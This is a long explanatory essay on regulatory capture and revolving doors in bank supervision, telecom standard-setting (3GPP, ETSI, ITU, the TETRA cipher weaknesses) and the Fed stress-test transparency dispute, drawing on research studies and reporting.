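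The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra purely for her performance, not for raising concerns about any bank. Goldman says it has long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and points out that she had applied unsuccessfully to work there. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and another called her "a breath of fresh air". She sued, but a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether her account was true. Segarra's recordings cover one team at one bank, and she was a party to the dispute.

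In ProMarket's interview with Kwak, the interviewer presents the Beim report and the recordings as evidence of influence without material self-interest. This may be correct, but people rarely discuss their hopes of a future job in front of colleagues, so the lack of such talk in the recordings is weak evidence that self-interest played no part. The recordings do show that a long career in banking need not make an examiner lenient. Segarra told her manager that the skills that had made her successful at banks did not seem to be the ones the Fed wanted. She knew from experience what a proper policy looked like, and she used that knowledge to contradict colleagues who thought well of Goldman's compliance work.

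The case also shows the danger of measuring performance by a boss's opinion, as the Dutch survey did. Segarra's manager praised her work, then told her he was there "to change the definition of what a good job is". He wanted her to be less blunt and to build consensus. If she had answered the Dutch questionnaire honestly that week, she might have rated her own performance low because she had been too hard on a bank.

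### How the Fed replied

Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, told the same Senate hearing that the Fed had already changed a great deal. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve now set policy for the 15 most important financial institutions, and the New York Fed supplied only three of its 16 members. A related committee made the important decisions about individual firms, so no single person or regional Reserve Bank could make them alone. Examiners spent less time at the banks and more at headquarters, where they could compare banks. They also rotated between banks, and managers assessed them on their willingness to share what they saw.

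Dudley added that since 2009 the Fed had taken 36 public enforcement actions against institutions the New York Fed supervised, including $1.2 billion in fines. These actions show that the Fed was willing to punish banks, but it is hard to infer more without knowing how many offences it missed or how the fines compared with what the banks gained.

Beim was not impressed by the committees. He told the senators that the Fed needed more independent thinkers rather than more vetting, because its people tended to defer to authority and to banks. From what he had heard, little had changed since 2009. Robert Hockett, a Cornell law professor who had worked at the New York Fed, said the Fed had published his plan for local governments to buy up mortgages worth more than the homes behind them, which the banking industry hated. But he had also heard several stories like Segarra's from friends and colleagues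 in New York and Washington, and he suggested that someone follow them up.

### Does the hope of a bank job make officials lenient?

Beim wanted regulators to wait three years before joining a bank they had regulated. Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, called for a lifetime ban, according to PBS. Their worry is that an official who hopes to work for a bank has a reason not to offend it. Going easy on a bank for that reason would be self-interest rather than cognitive capture, but the two can look alike from outside, so evidence about one affects how likely the other is.

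Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large collection of publicly available CVs to trace the careers of American state and federal bank regulators. They compared movements into and out of the agencies with the level of enforcement in each state. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, they explained that some people blame these movements for distorting regulation in favour of banks, while others see them as a way for agencies to attract skilled staff.

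Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and even more people joined the agencies at those times. If banks used jobs to reward leniency, a "quid pro quo", one would instead expect them to hire more regulators when enforcement was light.

They call the explanation that fits this pattern "regulatory schooling". When supervisors are strict, banks need people who understand the rules and how examiners apply them, so experience at an agency is worth more. The three economists suggest on VoxEU that bankers may also join an agency to learn. An official who wants a good job later then has a reason to be tough, because she can show employers her skill by handling difficult cases. The same incentive could lead officials to favour complicated rules, since their knowledge would be worth less if anybody could follow the rules.

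These figures cover whole states, however, and don't show which regulators the banks hired. A bank facing strict enforcement might try to hire the one examiner who had been lenient with it. The data also show that regulators' stays at the agencies became shorter over time, especially among the better educated, so an agency may lose its most capable staff even if none of them ever did a bank a favour.

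In a 2017 article in the *Review of Finance*, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied American financial firms that hired former regulators. They found that the firms' share prices tended to rise when the hires were announced, and that measures of the firms' risk fell soon afterwards. A firm that gained protection from regulators this way should have been able to take more risk, so the fall suggests that the firms were hiring for knowledge of risk management. But a firm might also hire a former regulator because its supervisor has just told it to fix its problems, in which case its risk would have fallen anyway. What happens after the move is also weak evidence of how the official behaved before it.

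In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, the accounting scholar Ed deHaan and three colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how hard the lawyers had pushed by, among other things, the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had got tougher results while at the SEC, though there was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers at its Washington headquarters.

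This is better evidence for the schooling explanation than movements in and out of an agency, because it connects individual careers with individual cases. Still, able lawyers may both win more and receive more job offers, even if the prospect of a job doesn't affect how hard they try. The data also contain only cases that the SEC brought, so the results would not show any leniency in choosing whom to charge, which is what Kidney feared in the Goldman Sachs case.

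### One bank, two supervisors

A bank may get a good rating because it is sound or because its supervisor is lenient, and comparing two supervisors' ratings of the same bank helps show which. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and the three economists who studied worker flows, makes this comparison. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule the banks can't choose. Both use the same rules and rating scale.

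Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported more bad loans when a federal examiner was in charge, which suggests that federal examiners made them admit losses that state examiners had let pass. More banks failed in the states whose supervisors were most lenient compared with federal ones.

Supervisors can therefore differ a great deal over the same bank. But the economists found no sign that the revolving door explained the difference. It arose partly because state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and partly because they had fewer resources. A state official who worries about local jobs might treat a bank leniently without admiring bankers or hoping to join them. The comparison doesn't rule out cognitive capture, because the economists didn't measure what examiners believed, and state examiners may have been closer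 to local bankers.

### Staff on loan

Some officials are secondees, employees whom a firm lends to a regulator or ministry for a fixed time, often while still paying their salaries. Secondees know current industry practice and may cost the government little. They also have a stronger reason than most officials to think about what their next employer wants, because they already know which firm they will return to.

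In its April 2013 report *Tax avoidance: the role of large accountancy firms*, the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examined how the four largest accountancy firms lent staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax laws. The firms employed almost 9,000 people on tax in Britain. They had about four times as many staff as the tax authority working on transfer pricing, which concerns the prices that parts of a multinational company charge one another.

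The committee objected that these people went back to their firms knowing the new laws in detail and could help clients get around them. One of the firms, KPMG, had lent staff who advised on rules for foreign subsidiaries and on a lower tax rate for profits from patents, and it then mentioned their role in its marketing material. The firms replied that their staff had provided technical advice and had not decided policy.

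This is good evidence that the government depended on the firms and that the firms gained something valuable in return, but weak evidence that Treasury officials came to think like accountants. Ministers wanted the patent tax rate in order to attract companies to Britain, so they may have needed help drafting it but no persuading of its purpose. The committee's main concern was also that knowledge was leaving the government, whereas cognitive capture depends on officials adopting the industry's ideas.

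There is even less evidence on secondments from banks to their supervisors. The Dutch survey and the American career studies do not separate secondees from other staff, and the accountants' experience may not apply, because advising on a tax law is different from judging one's own employer's competitors. A proper test would compare how secondees and permanent staff rated the same banks. It would also need to follow the permanent staff after the secondees left, to see whether their judgements had changed.

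## Who supplies the knowledge in telecom standards, and does it bend the result?

Secondees advise the officials who write rules, but in mobile telecoms, company engineers write most of the rules themselves. Governments then adopt these rules or refer to them. A handful of large firms supply most of the proposals, and well-connected firms are more likely to get theirs accepted. There is much less evidence that this gives the public worse standards, partly because rival firms check one another's work in the open. The clearest failure involved police radio ciphers that Europe's telecoms standards body kept secret for more than 25 years.

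### How engineers write a mobile standard

The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for 3G, 4G and 5G networks and has begun work on 6G. It is a partnership of seven regional standards organisations, including the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and its counterparts in the United States and China. A firm that joins one of the seven can send engineers to 3GPP's meetings. Anyone may read the documents, according to 3GPP's *How We Work*, but only members may attend and contribute.

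*Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015) describes how 3GPP develops a standard. A firm that wants phones to use less power while they wait for a call, for example, needs at least three other members to support the idea and promise to work on it. 3GPP then divides the job into smaller tasks for its working groups, which each meet six to eight times a year. Members submit technical papers, called contributions, on how to do each task. An engineer presents her contribution at a meeting, where anyone may object. If someone does, she has to agree a revised version with the objector and bring it back, sometimes more than once.

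The group's chair, usually an employee of a member company, judges whether the meeting has reached consensus. If it hasn't, the chair may call a vote, and the contribution then needs 71 per cent of the vote to pass. When a specification is about 80 per cent complete, a higher-level group can approve it. After that, members can alter it only through a formal change request.

The seven partners publish the finished specifications as standards. Governments get involved at different points. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, recognised two competing 3G systems under its own label. The European Commission can ask ETSI for a standard to support a law, and a manufacturer that follows the standard can generally presume that its product complies with that law. Even without a law, equipment has to follow the specifications to work with everyone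 else's. One design flaw in a 3GPP specification can therefore spread to networks all over the world, as *CellularS2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about mobile security, points out.

### Who has a vote

Only member states have a formal vote at the ITU. Companies can join as "sector members", which lets them submit proposals and take part in the study groups that draft standards. Most technical texts pass without a vote if nobody objects.

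Company employees also sit in national delegations. The US State Department has long included staff from telecoms and satellite companies in its delegations to ITU conferences. A delegate may therefore represent her country while working for a company with a stake in the result. Baron and Kanevskaia (2023) note in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* that a national position at the ITU is supposed to reflect the interests of the state. By contrast, national committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) mainly seek agreement among their own country's industries.

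| Body | Who votes | How companies take part |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | Member states | As sector members, or inside a national delegation |
| ETSI | Mostly companies, and larger ones have more votes; since July 2023, only national standards bodies on standards the Commission requests | As direct members |
| 3GPP | Member organisations, mostly companies, with one vote each | As members of one of the seven partners |

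Each individual member of 3GPP has one vote, but a multinational can get several votes by entering its subsidiaries as separate members. In August 2000, 88 of the 338 individual members were regional subsidiaries of multinationals, according to figures in Leiponen's *Clubs and Standards* (2005).

### A few firms do most of the writing

Baron, Gupta and Roberts collected 3GPP's public records of meetings and papers. Two of the three worked for Qualcomm, which earns much of its profit from mobile patents, but other researchers can check the same records. Between 2005 and 2013, members submitted 301,316 papers. Of the 492 firms that attended meetings, nine submitted 60 per cent of the papers and 161 submitted none. The ten busiest firms wrote 47 per cent of the papers in the group that sets service requirements, and 79 per cent in one of the core network groups.

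Taking part in meetings takes a lot of time. Baron and colleagues estimate that participants spent 3.45 million hours in them between 2005 and 2014, roughly what 2,000 people would work in a year. A consumer group could hardly match that, or even follow the papers, which peaked at 50,519 in 2009.

The meetings dealt with the contributions as follows:

| Outcome | Share of contributions |
|---|---|
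| Approved | 27% |
| Sent back for revision | 24% |
| Noted for information | 21% |
| Not discussed, usually for lack of time | 15% |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 7% |
| No record | 6% |

Meetings seldom rejected a paper outright, but they left twice as many undiscussed as they rejected. The chair decides which papers a meeting will review, so a proposal can fail without anyone arguing against it. These totals can't show whether chairs used that power to help their employers. They do resemble the overload that Wagner found in American rule-making, except that here the largest firms have enough engineers to read what their rivals submit, so the burden falls mainly on small firms and outsiders.

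A firm that submits nothing may still get what it wants from taking part. In 2000 only 58 of more than 300 members joined the coalitions that proposed new work, and Leiponen thinks most of the others attended to learn what was coming. She draws on the social scientists Susanne Schmidt and Raymund Werle, who argue that firms often can't tell in advance which technical solution would suit them best, and that many care more about having a solution that works than about which one is chosen. A small manufacturer, for example, may be happy to let Ericsson draft the standard as long as its own phones connect.

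*Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) found a similar concentration at the World Wide Web Consortium by counting the representatives each organisation sent to the consortium's groups. Representation was more unequal in the members-only groups than in the open ones. A random sample of 397 organisations from the open groups had only a 1.1 per cent chance of being as unequal. Excluding non-members may favour large firms, but the members-only groups also write the official standards, so large firms have more reason to send people there.

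### Do well-connected firms get their way?

Telecoms firms also meet in dozens of smaller industry groups, where they can agree on a proposal before it reaches 3GPP. In 2002 Motorola belonged to more than 30 industry bodies besides 3GPP. Leiponen examined 122 firms, about half of 3GPP's corporate membership, to see whether those in more of these groups had more influence. She compared their memberships in 2000 with their record at 3GPP over the next two years, allowing for differences in size, patents, industry and region.

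Each additional membership went with about 25 per cent more posts as chair or vice-chair. If that held across the whole range, a firm in eleven groups would have about nine times as many posts as a similar firm in one. With an additional membership, a firm's success rate for change requests was also about ten percentage points higher. That figure overstates the difference for a typical firm, because only about a third of the firms made any requests and the statistical model has to allow for all the zeros. Private alliances between firms, such as joint ventures, had no clear link with either measure.

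Leiponen warns that a comparison like this can't establish the cause, because a company that cares a great deal about standards will probably join more industry groups, send better engineers and win more arguments. Her sample also contained too many large, successful firms.

*Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) uses data that followed firms over time. An earlier working paper of the same title found that taking part in outside technical consortia increased a firm's contributions to new specifications. Once the firm had become central to the committees, it could gain further influence through change requests. This order of events makes it more plausible that connections help, although a firm's ambition could still explain every step. *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2014) adds that firms contribute partly to improve their place in the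 network, so the number of contributions a firm makes reflects more than how much it knows.

Contact may also change what engineers pay attention to. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, studied 32 wireless consortia between 2000 and 2005. Firms that met in them became more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to the 3G standard. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that ideas spread through contact, but a citation shows only that one firm knew of another's work. The study also concerns influence between firms, whereas cognitive capture is about officials.

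None of this research establishes that the wrong proposals won. Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu came closer in a 1990 study of how committees chose between competing technologies. The size of the firms behind a technology and the number of papers they submitted affected its chances of being adopted, but its technical superiority had no clear effect. Superiority is hard to measure, however, and the study is older than 3GPP. At 3GPP more than half of all change requests are essential corrections, so a firm with many successful requests may simply be good at finding mistakes.

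For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about who prevails at ISO and IEC. They found that money and technical skill were not enough, and that firms did better when their national standards body told them early about new proposals and could present a single national position. This favoured European firms over American ones, because the United States has many competing standards organisations.

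The finding fits Lall's argument that the large banks won on Basel II because they arrived first. But Büthe and Mattli relied on companies' own accounts of their influence. Telecoms also differs from the fields they studied, because an American firm that joins 3GPP represents itself and so has less need of a well-organised national body.

### Chinese firms and facial recognition at the ITU

In late 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, based on leaked ITU documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) connected the proposals with China's surveillance of its Uighur minority, which had helped the industry grow.

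The worry was partly about who would adopt the standards. Baron and Kanevskaia write that countries in Africa and Asia adopt ITU standards as regulatory policy. A ministry without its own specialists could take over a text drafted by equipment sellers, along with their assumptions about what the cameras are for. This is clearly dependence, but it would be cognitive capture only if officials also came to share the sellers' view of surveillance. The news reports describe the proposals, not what officials later thought of them. A government that already wanted the cameras would not have needed persuading, and standards that let different companies' equipment work together could even make it less dependent on one supplier.

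The broader claim that China has taken over the standards bodies is too strong. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) concluded that Chinese representation was far from disproportionate, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) accepted only parts of that claim. Baron and Kanevskaia found that in 3GPP and two other bodies, Chinese participants made up a smaller share of working-group chairs than of meeting attendees, and most attendees were still Western. China's share of leadership posts had risen most notably at the ITU, where a Huawei employee chaired the study group on multimedia.

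Huawei stands out more than China as a whole. In recent years it sent more people than any other company to each of the three bodies. It also held more than its share of chairs, as did other large companies, including Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm at 3GPP. Baron and Kanevskaia found that experience in standards work was the best predictor of who became a chair. This favors companies that can afford to send many engineers for many years, even if every election is fair.

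It is also unclear whether a Chinese company brings its own view or the state's. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* describes subsidies and rewards for companies that work on standards, with state institutions formally in charge. Yet experts from private firms reportedly do much of the committee work. If officials in Beijing rely on those experts to tell them which standards China needs, the companies may influence the state as well as be influenced by it.

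### Europe gives national bodies the last word

The European Commission complained in 2022 that ETSI's voting rules let some multinationals hold more votes than the bodies representing all other stakeholders. Since 9 July 2023, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) has allowed only national standards bodies to decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard, begin the work it needs, or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard.

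The same rule covers Europe's two other recognised standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which are also writing the European standards for AI. National bodies already ran both, so the change mattered most at ETSI. CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023) explains that the two organisations now limit these decisions to members from the European Economic Area, which excludes Britain's.

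In a text published by the Council of the EU, the lawmakers said these decisions should reflect the Union's interests, policy aims and values, as well as the public interest. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023), at the free-trade think tank ECIPE, argued instead that the strategy behind the reform rested mainly on a belief that the old process favoured multinationals from outside the EU. They also argued that political control could damage a system that worked. If they are right about the motive, the reform partly resembles the Basel talks, where regulators were most protective when a rule threatened their own country's largest bank.

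The reform changes who votes, but company engineers still write the technical text at ETSI, and national bodies still rely on company experts to judge its quality. A national delegate who votes on a radio standard may know only what the manufacturers have told her. The new rule can stop a few firms from outvoting everybody else, but it doesn't reduce this dependence on industry expertise. It also doesn't apply to 3GPP's own votes. EU law separately requires ETSI to report on how well national bodies represent small firms, consumers and environmental groups (ETSI, 2025). That representation matters more now that national bodies have the final say.

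### Where the banking comparison fails

When Ericsson submits a proposal to 3GPP, engineers from Nokia, Huawei and Qualcomm review it. They have the skill to find its faults and may profit from pointing them out. Network operators such as Vodafone, which will have to buy the equipment, also take part. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes the process as "contribution-driven", so a rival that dislikes a proposal can submit its own. By contrast, the supervisor who received a German bank's estimate of default had to judge it alone, and no other bank had a reason to help her.

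In 2016, 3GPP had to choose the error-correcting codes for 5G, which let a phone recover data that interference has damaged. Huawei championed polar codes, invented by the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan. Qualcomm and others backed low-density parity-check codes, which date from research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s. The working group chose parity-check codes for users' data and polar codes for the signals that control the connection.

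The companies also did not simply vote by nationality. Lenovo, a Chinese firm, supported the parity-check codes at one of the meetings. When this became widely known in China in 2018, people online accused the company of betraying its country, and both Lenovo and Huawei had to defend Lenovo's conduct.

Neither Huawei nor Qualcomm could dictate the outcome, despite their wealth and expertise. Using different codes for data and control signals may have been good engineering, since the two have different needs and 4G also used separate codes. It may equally have been a bargain that gave each camp something. Rivals are good at exposing weak technical claims, but they can also settle a dispute by putting both sides' patents into the standard and leaving phone buyers to pay the royalties.

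Rivalry between firms protects the public least when all the firms want the same thing. Every manufacturer gains from selling more equipment, and none gains much from telling customers that a feature all manufacturers sell is insecure.

### The secret TETRA ciphers

In the mid-1990s ETSI standardised TETRA, a radio system for police, ambulance crews and armed forces that railways and power companies also use. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the ciphers secret, and manufacturers could see them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 three researchers at Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security company, announced that they had extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and found serious weaknesses.

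One cipher, TEA1, officially used an 80-bit key. A step inside it cut the key to 32 bits, which reduced the number of possible keys from about 1.2 trillion trillion to 4.3 billion. The researchers could find the right key in about a minute on ordinary hardware and then listen in.

ETSI's experts had not overlooked this. ETSI said export controls had determined how strong the encryption could be. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* on a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, in which the representative of an Italian radio manufacturer described its TETRA encryption as weaker than 40 bits. Some insiders plainly knew the encryption was weak, but many of the organisations that bought the radios did not. Secrecy and government export policy left the public worse served, and neither required any insider to hold a mistaken belief.

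Another flaw is better evidence of what a closed group can miss. TETRA radios use the time to generate the stream of digits that scrambles a message, and they take the time from the network without checking that the signal is genuine. An attacker could send a radio a false time, make it repeat an earlier stream and use that to recover messages. The flaw also affected the stronger ciphers, including those for European police, and it is hard to see who would have wanted it. Competing manufacturers had access to the design for decades, but the confidentiality agreements stopped them from publishing criticism and kept out the academics who look for such faults.

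Outsiders did much better with 5G, whose specifications are public. In 2018 David Basin and colleagues used software to check the proposed method for a phone and a network to prove their identities to each other. They found that it guaranteed some important security properties only under assumptions that were missing from the standard. They could do this before most 5G networks opened and without any manufacturer's permission.

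ETSI revised the TETRA standard in 2022, after Midnight Blue reported the flaws, and agreed in late 2023 to publish the ciphers. One case can't show how often closed groups make such mistakes, particularly since flaws in secret designs are less likely to become known.

### The company's view or the engineer's?

Engineers from rival firms may still share an outlook because they have similar training, meet several times a year and often stay in standards work when they change jobs. 3GPP requires chairs to act in its interest rather than their employer's. A chair who moves to another company can keep the post if the new employer supports her and the group agrees, which suggests members value the person as well as the firm. Baron and Kanevskaia see a strong culture of individual independence in these bodies, but also mention repeated accusations that chairs favoured their own companies.

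A shared engineering culture could lead a whole committee to neglect the same issues, even when this serves no single firm. People who care most about speed and compatibility may give too little thought to privacy, or to whether a technology should exist. Kwak's account of group identity would predict this, with the profession as the group. If so, removing one powerful company would do little to correct the neglect.

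The treatment of wiretapping suggests that training is not the whole explanation. In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers take part as individuals, decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping when writing its standards. 3GPP has a group that writes specifications for lawful interception, so that police with a warrant can listen to calls. Many of the same companies send engineers to both. The engineers at 3GPP may have much the same opinions about surveillance as their colleagues elsewhere, but they design networks for telecoms operators, which need government licences and usually have a legal duty to make interception possible.

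## Can a regulator become less dependent without becoming less competent?

A regulator can become less dependent on firms without losing competence, but it usually has to pay for its own experts and models. Keeping industry people out is cheaper but looks less promising. American state bank examiners were tougher where their agencies spent more of their budgets on training and kept more experienced staff. The Federal Reserve built its own models of how banks would fare in a deep recession. The banks then sued over the models' secrecy, and in 2026 they largely got what they wanted.

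Most people who understand an industry learned about it by working there. Financial supervisors need constant contact with banks to keep up with new products and risks, and *Making Good Financial Regulation* (Pagliari, 2012) describes it as a paradox that the same contact may lead them to favour the banks. Refusing to hire from banks would also exclude people like Carmen Segarra, who had worked at banks before she became a New York Fed examiner and challenged Goldman Sachs over its conflict-of-interest policy.

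### Bias or ignorance?

Suppose a former banker underestimates a bank's losses by $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $5 million. A newcomer to finance has no bias, but his estimates have a standard deviation of $15 million. His typical error on one bank is $15 million, while hers is √(10² + 5²), or about $11 million, so she is the better judge of any single bank.

Across 100 similar banks, his mistakes mostly cancel out, and the average of his estimates will typically be wrong by only about $1.5 million. The average of hers will still be about $10 million too low, because she makes the same mistake every time. On these figures, a government should prefer the former banker if it is worried about one particular bank and the newcomer if it is worried about the whole system.

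The example assumes that ignorant officials are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Ignorant bank examiners may be mostly too lenient, because someone who can't follow a bank's accounts is more likely to miss a problem than to invent one. If so, an agency that bars former bankers could be just as lenient as before and worse at judging individual banks.

### A second agency at the same bank

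Agencies can move examiners between banks, as the New York Fed began doing after the crisis, so that nobody stays at one bank long enough to become attached to it. But each new examiner has to learn how the bank works, often from its own managers. Researchers have little direct evidence on whether moving individual examiners makes them tougher, but they know much more about what happens when two agencies share responsibility for a bank.

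Agarwal and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners were tougher than state examiners at the same banks. Under a 1994 law meant to reduce red tape, the two took turns examining the banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Each examination ended with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

In the 2013 manuscript of the paper, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues divide the changes in ratings as follows:

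| Change in rating | Made by federal agencies | Made by state agencies |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. On average, ratings got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one.

Banks that federal examiners had rated more severely than their state colleagues did were more likely to become "problem banks" later, which suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh. A rating gap one standard deviation larger raised that likelihood by 40 per cent. This test is partly circular, because a problem bank is one with a rating of 4 or 5, and a harsh examiner can give it that rating. Better evidence comes from the sale of failed banks' assets, which fetched less relative to their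 book value in states with more lenient examiners.

Many of these banks had faced both agencies at every examination before the agencies began taking turns. After the change, their ratings improved compared with those of similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same, and they reported fewer bad loans. Their costs also fell, as the law intended. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that alternating made supervision more lenient, because the tougher agency was present only half the time. A second agency is therefore a useful check if it is stricter or better informed than the first, but less useful if the two take turns.

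State examiners were closer to the federal standard where their agency spent a larger share of its budget on training and where more of them had over five years' experience. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. The result for experience is some evidence that long contact with banks does not generally make officials lenient. But the states differ in other ways, and examiners who were unhappy with their work may have left early.

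Training also can't remove every reason for leniency. A fall of one standard deviation in training spending was associated with about 10 per cent more leniency, while a rise of one standard deviation in local unemployment was associated with about 50 per cent more. Better-trained state examiners would presumably still worry about local jobs.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars officials from taking certain jobs, or from lobbying their old agency, for a set time after they leave. An official who can't go straight to a bank has less reason to please it. But ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) explains that talented people may not join an agency that limits where they can work next.

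*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses payroll records for 22 million US federal employees to study restrictions on the jobs they can take after leaving government. Some of these restrictions apply only to employees whose base salary is above a threshold. The paper finds an unusually large number of salaries just below the threshold, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers. This suggests that some officials kept their pay down to protect their prospects outside government.

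Tighter revolving-door restrictions appear to have little effect on recruitment. *Closing the Revolving Door*, a research summary from Drexel's LeBow business school, estimates that they would reduce the supply of labour to the public sector by only 0.14 per cent. Removing all restrictions would increase it by 0.07 per cent, but would also make regulators almost 3 per cent more lenient and save firms about $340 million a year in compliance costs. Whether the public would lose from this leniency depends on how much of that compliance spending protects people.

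These changes are estimates of what would happen under different rules, and nobody has observed them. Even if the total number of recruits changed little, the loss could be larger among the most skilled, who have the best offers elsewhere. The estimate for tighter restrictions is also a poor guide to the effects of a lifetime ban like the one Sheila Bair proposed.

The salary records show that officials think about future jobs, but not whether this makes them lenient. SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency generally got tougher results while at the SEC. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues against uniform restrictions because the revolving door can help or harm regulation, depending on the agency an official leaves and the job she takes.

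Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before joining firms they regulated, can reduce the influence of self-interest but do little about cognitive capture. An official who believes a bank's account of its risks will still believe it if she is barred from working there next year. If the rule leads her to stay at the agency longer, she will also be exposed to the bank's view for longer.

### The Federal Reserve's own models

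The Fed's annual stress test applies to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and 32 took part in 2026. It works in three steps:

1. The Fed invents a recession. In the 2026 scenario, as the Federal Reserve (2026) describes it, unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent.
2. The Fed's own models estimate what each bank would lose and earn in that recession, given the loans and other assets it holds.
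3. The Fed calculates how far the bank's capital would fall. It uses the result to set a "stress capital buffer", which the bank must hold on top of the minimum.

Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its capital ratio falls from 12 to 8 per cent in the test. Leaving dividends aside, it needs a buffer of about four percentage points, or $20 billion. If a milder model showed the ratio falling only to 9 per cent, the buffer would be $15 billion.

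A bank can't reduce this buffer by underestimating a borrower's probability of default, as German banks did under Basel II, because the Fed makes the estimate. The test thus replaces the bank's model, while the output floor and the leverage ratio only limit how much the bank benefits from it. The Fed still depends on banks to tell it what they hold. In the first test, during the financial crisis, regulators built models of loss rates and then went back and forth with the banks to assess their exposures, according to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025).

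The Fed needs skilled staff to use its own model, and a mistake in that model affects every bank at once. The Fed also can't easily prove that its estimates are better than the banks', because the recession in the scenario hasn't happened.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

For years the Fed published its general method but kept many of the equations and variables secret. In December 2024 banking trade groups sued, complaining that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjustified capital requirements (Hintze, 2026). The two sides then asked the court to pause the case, and the Fed said it would disclose its models and invite comments on future scenarios and important model changes (PwC, *Our Take*, 2025).

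In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing its full stress test models. It released the equations, variables and coefficients with the proposal, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Banks therefore had the models before the public could comment on whether to disclose them. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said she was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), whose publisher was one of the plaintiffs, she criticised the test for its secrecy, its "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and its lack of a meaningful appeals process.

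One argument for disclosure is accuracy. A bank that has lent to farmers for decades may know that the Fed has misunderstood farm loans, but it can't point out the mistake in an equation it has never seen. Another is fairness, because a bank can't plan for a requirement it can't calculate for itself, or effectively challenge one that is wrong.

Michael Barr, who cast the vote against, made the opposite case in ten points in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). His most important point is that banks will adjust their portfolios to suit the model. Suppose the model assumes that office loans and warehouse loans would each lose 5 per cent in a recession, but a bank knows from its own records that office loans would lose 8 per cent and warehouse loans 2 per cent. Office loans pay more interest because they are riskier. Once the bank sees that the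 test treats the two alike, it can switch to office loans and earn the extra interest without needing more capital.

Other banks can read the same model and do the same. Barr fears that they will crowd into assets whose risk the Fed underestimates and put less effort into measuring risk themselves. He calls this a "model monoculture".

His other main objection is that public comments could act as a "one-way ratchet". Suppose the model contains ten mistakes of equal size, five that make banks look too risky and five that make them look too safe. The banks report the first five, and the Fed corrects them. Each correction is right, but the model is now too lenient overall because nobody had a reason to report the other five.

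Barr also claimed that the Fed had already weakened the test. Its proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have left projected capital ratios about one percentage point higher in 2024 or 2025, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would use the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. If he is right, the Fed would be giving up some of the independence its own models were meant to provide.

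Some evidence supports his worry about gaming. In the examiner study, banks' reported costs, profits and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, which suggests the banks were preparing for stricter supervision. Behn and colleagues also expected banks to game models built by supervisors. But neither study measured what happens when a regulator publishes a stress-test model. Barr complained that the Fed had acknowledged more gaming was likely but had not estimated its effect on capital.

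The secret TETRA ciphers show the risk of designs that outsiders can't inspect. However, a good cipher stays secure after publication because its key is still secret. The closest equivalent to a key in a stress test is the scenario, which the Fed now also publishes for comment.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

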